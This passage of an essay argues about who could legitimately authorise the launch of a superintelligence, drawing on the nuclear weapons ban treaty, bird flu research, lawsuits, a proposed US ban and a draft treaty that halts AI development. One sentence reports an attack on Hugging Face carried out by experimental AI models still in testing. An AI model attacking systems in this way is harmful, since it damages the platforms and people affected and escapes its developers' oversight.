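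In 2017, 122 countries voted at the United Nations to adopt a treaty that bans making, possessing or using nuclear weapons in any circumstances (Kawasaki, 2026, *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*). It came into force in 2021. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that 101 countries have joined or are joining, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has. The allies that the United States protects with its nuclear weapons, including the NATO countries and Japan, have not joined either.

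The treaty binds only the states that join it, so the nuclear powers still have their weapons. But it lets neutral countries formally state that they have not agreed to the danger. A nuclear power can argue that deterrence prevents wars and makes everyone safer, much as a careful developer argues that it lowers the total risk from AI. Even if the nuclear power is right about the results, the states that signed the treaty have refused to let the nuclear powers decide for them.

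The objectors can't claim to speak for the whole world either. They are a majority of countries, but the nine nuclear-armed states contain almost half of the world's people, and many of the objecting governments never asked their own citizens. Whether humanity has rejected nuclear weapons therefore depends partly on whether we count governments or people.

People harmed by nuclear tests are still waiting for much of what they are owed. Karina Lester told Democracy Now! that British tests in South Australia in 1953 blinded her father. At the first review conference of the nuclear weapons ban treaty, which ended in December 2026, governments agreed to help communities harmed by testing but put off creating an international fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

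Governments negotiated the ban on nuclear weapons more than seventy years after the first bomb, by which time it required powerful states to give up weapons they already had. A ban on superintelligence would be easier in one respect, because no state would have to give one up.

### Pathogens made under one country's rules

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, announced that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn how a pandemic might begin. If such a virus escaped and spread as easily among people, it could cause a pandemic.

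The United States paused its funding for some research of this kind in 2014 and ended the pause in 2017, after adopting a new review process. Both decisions affected the safety of people everywhere, but foreigners had no vote on either. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier thought the true risk was far lower. The public had to rely on national officials to decide who was right.

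Nicholas Evans, Lipsitch and Meira Levinson argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2015 that research ethics has a gap. Its rules protect the subjects of an experiment, and laboratory safety rules have mainly protected staff, but a woman on another continent who might catch an escaped virus is neither a subject nor a staff member. They proposed to fill the gap with two requirements from the Nuremberg Code: an experiment must promise benefits to society that no other method could provide, and its risks must be in proportion to its humanitarian importance.

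The developer would struggle to meet the first requirement if a specialised medical AI, or a later, safer launch, could provide most of the same cures. But these requirements only limit what a reviewer may approve, and don't settle who the reviewer should be. For example, an American committee could apply both perfectly and still have no mandate from anyone in Brazil.

### What the law requires now

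In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They rely partly on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing harm that could be serious and irreversible. They argue that this principle, combined with the human right to life, obliges states to regulate AI before the danger is proven. They note that the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI do not directly address extinction.

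This is an argument about what existing law implies, and no treaty explicitly states the duty. Lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires. The principle also gives little help in choosing a launch date, since the 620 million deaths during a ten-year wait are irreversible too. Under human rights treaties, states have traditionally owed duties mainly to people in their own territory or under their control, so the girl in Azerbaijan might find it hard to invoke these treaties against the United States.

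If the argument succeeds, a government can't treat the launch as a private matter, because leaving the decision to a company would breach a duty to the people at risk. But a duty to regulate the risk is different from a power to approve it, and nothing in the argument suggests that a government could satisfy the right to life by licensing a 10% chance of extinction.

American law does not require a developer to get permission before it builds a superintelligence. In 2026 the federal government began reviewing some leading models before release, but the reviews are voluntary. They may also come too late, because the attack on Hugging Face came from experimental models that OpenAI was still testing.

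On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The groups argue that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California statute against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of their own technology. It also cites a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

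Other cases seek less. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight states want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it has more safeguards.

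These cases show how poorly existing law fits the complaint. As Swenson reports, the nonprofits say that the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other planned work. That injury is far smaller than the one they fear, but courts are used to hearing claims from people who have already lost something. A San Francisco judge also has no mandate from the world, though she has ordinary authority over companies that do business in California and could use it to restrain them. If she refused, she would be deciding only that this statute does not forbid the risk or that these plaintiffs cannot enforce the statute, which is not the same as approving the risk on anyone's behalf.

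A legislature could decide by law whether to allow the risk. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set rules. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison and, for companies, the "corporate death penalty." Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek similar bans around the world. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

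The bill's definition covers much more than the machine in the running example. It includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which today's best models arguably do already. The ban would be permanent, with no test that a safe superintelligence could pass, though a later Congress could repeal it. That makes the ban easier to authorise than a launch, because Americans who came to regret it could vote for candidates who would end it. The man of 90 could not wait for a repeal, and if he lives in Japan he could not vote for those candidates.

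### "Strong public buy-in"

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in", as quoted by Scher and colleagues. Rost counts more than 133,000 signatories.

It is sensible to require agreement from both scientists and the public. If scientists alone could lift the ban, they would be deciding for everyone else on the grounds that they know more, and Estlund identifies that inference from knowledge to authority as a fallacy. If the public alone could lift it, a popular machine might go ahead even if most experts expected it to kill people.

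But both conditions are vague. "Safely" might mean a risk of 2% or one in a million, though few engineers would call a bridge safe with a 2% chance of killing everyone who used it. The statement probably rules out both launches in the example. "Buy-in" could mean a world vote, a run of favourable opinion polls or just a lack of protest, and these would give very different amounts of authority. A developer with a billion satisfied users might say it already had buy-in.

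It also matters which countries' publics have to agree. The first superintelligence might have strong support in the country that built it and very little elsewhere. Someone also has to decide when the conditions for lifting the ban have been met. If the developer decides, it can lift the ban whenever it thinks it is ready.

The signatures aren't a mandate either, because about one person in 60,000 signed and the signers were self-selected. The signatures are good evidence that many people want a say, but they don't show what humanity would decide if it had one.

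### A ban needs authority too

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would put such a ban into practice. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council. The treaty would forbid anyone to train an AI model using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetical operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations for its R1 model, which came out in early 2025. Anyone with more than 16 of the leading AI chips of that time (about $500,000 worth) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that might lead to superintelligence. Members could impose sanctions on countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

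A scientist in Brazil could reasonably ask who gave Washington and Beijing the right to decide what she may study. If opposition from 30% of voters makes a launch illegitimate, it is hard to see why a ban that 30% oppose should be acceptable. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement so that it stays flexible, but this also keeps most of humanity out of the decision.

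The best reply is that stopping a danger takes less authority than creating one. A passer-by may take a drunk driver's keys, although she has no authority to license anyone to drive drunk. Similarly, two governments that could never authorise a 10% risk to everyone might still be entitled to stop someone else from imposing it.

But the passer-by must give the keys back in the morning, while Scher and colleagues expect their halt might last for decades. At the current rate, about 1.2 billion people die in twenty years. A successful launch would save many of them, so they could fairly ask for a stronger justification for the delay than an emergency power. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to expand. This danger applies here because Bostrom and colleagues think preventing a global catastrophe of this kind might require intensive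 worldwide surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, though they think the present course is riskier in this respect too.

So a short halt could begin on the authority of the governments able to enforce it, but that authority would weaken with time. To continue the halt, they would have to publish the evidence, let people challenge the restrictions before independent judges, admit more countries to the council and ask for approval again at fixed intervals. Under a ban that met none of these conditions, two governments instead of a company would hold the kind of unchecked power over everyone that Maheshwari and Nyholm call domination.

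### Whether anyone could approve a launch

Perhaps nobody could have the authority to approve the risk, because small children and future people can't agree to it, and a majority can't give up a minority's right to life. This argument is persuasive when the risk is 10% and a safer launch is available. But if it were applied to every risk, then like the universal veto, it would forbid even a one-in-a-million launch that protected humanity from much greater dangers.

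Another objection is that authority matters less than results. Suppose a company launches without permission at a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, while in another world a freely elected global assembly approves a launch at a 10% risk. Most of us would rather live in the company's world. Someone who defends the need for authority has to admit this, and also that people who survived the company's launch might quickly forgive the company.

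People who say that only results matter have to rely on somebody's forecast, because nobody can know the results in advance. Without any outside authority, that forecast will usually be the developer's. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that diverse groups deliberating together can make better decisions than individual experts. If she is right, a concern for results is a reason to involve more people, particularly when the expert stands to profit from one answer.

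People also want control of their lives for its own sake. Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives. A launch without permission takes some of this control from everyone, including those who would have said yes.

Most plausibly, a fair global procedure could approve some launches. It would have to offer waiting as an option, give people the evidence and time to understand it, and protect children and future people by capping the risk that voters could accept. The cap might be higher if humanity were already in greater danger from something else. In the running example, launching now would almost certainly exceed the cap, and launching in ten years with a 2% risk probably would too, unless the alternatives had become much worse.

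No procedure exists for approving such a risk, and rival governments may never agree on one. That doesn't give the developer the right to decide. If a family can't agree on who may sell their house, the decision doesn't pass to the estate agent. But the lack of a procedure makes delay more harmful, because about 62 million people die in each year that governments spend designing one. Governments would do better to start before anyone has a machine ready to launch.
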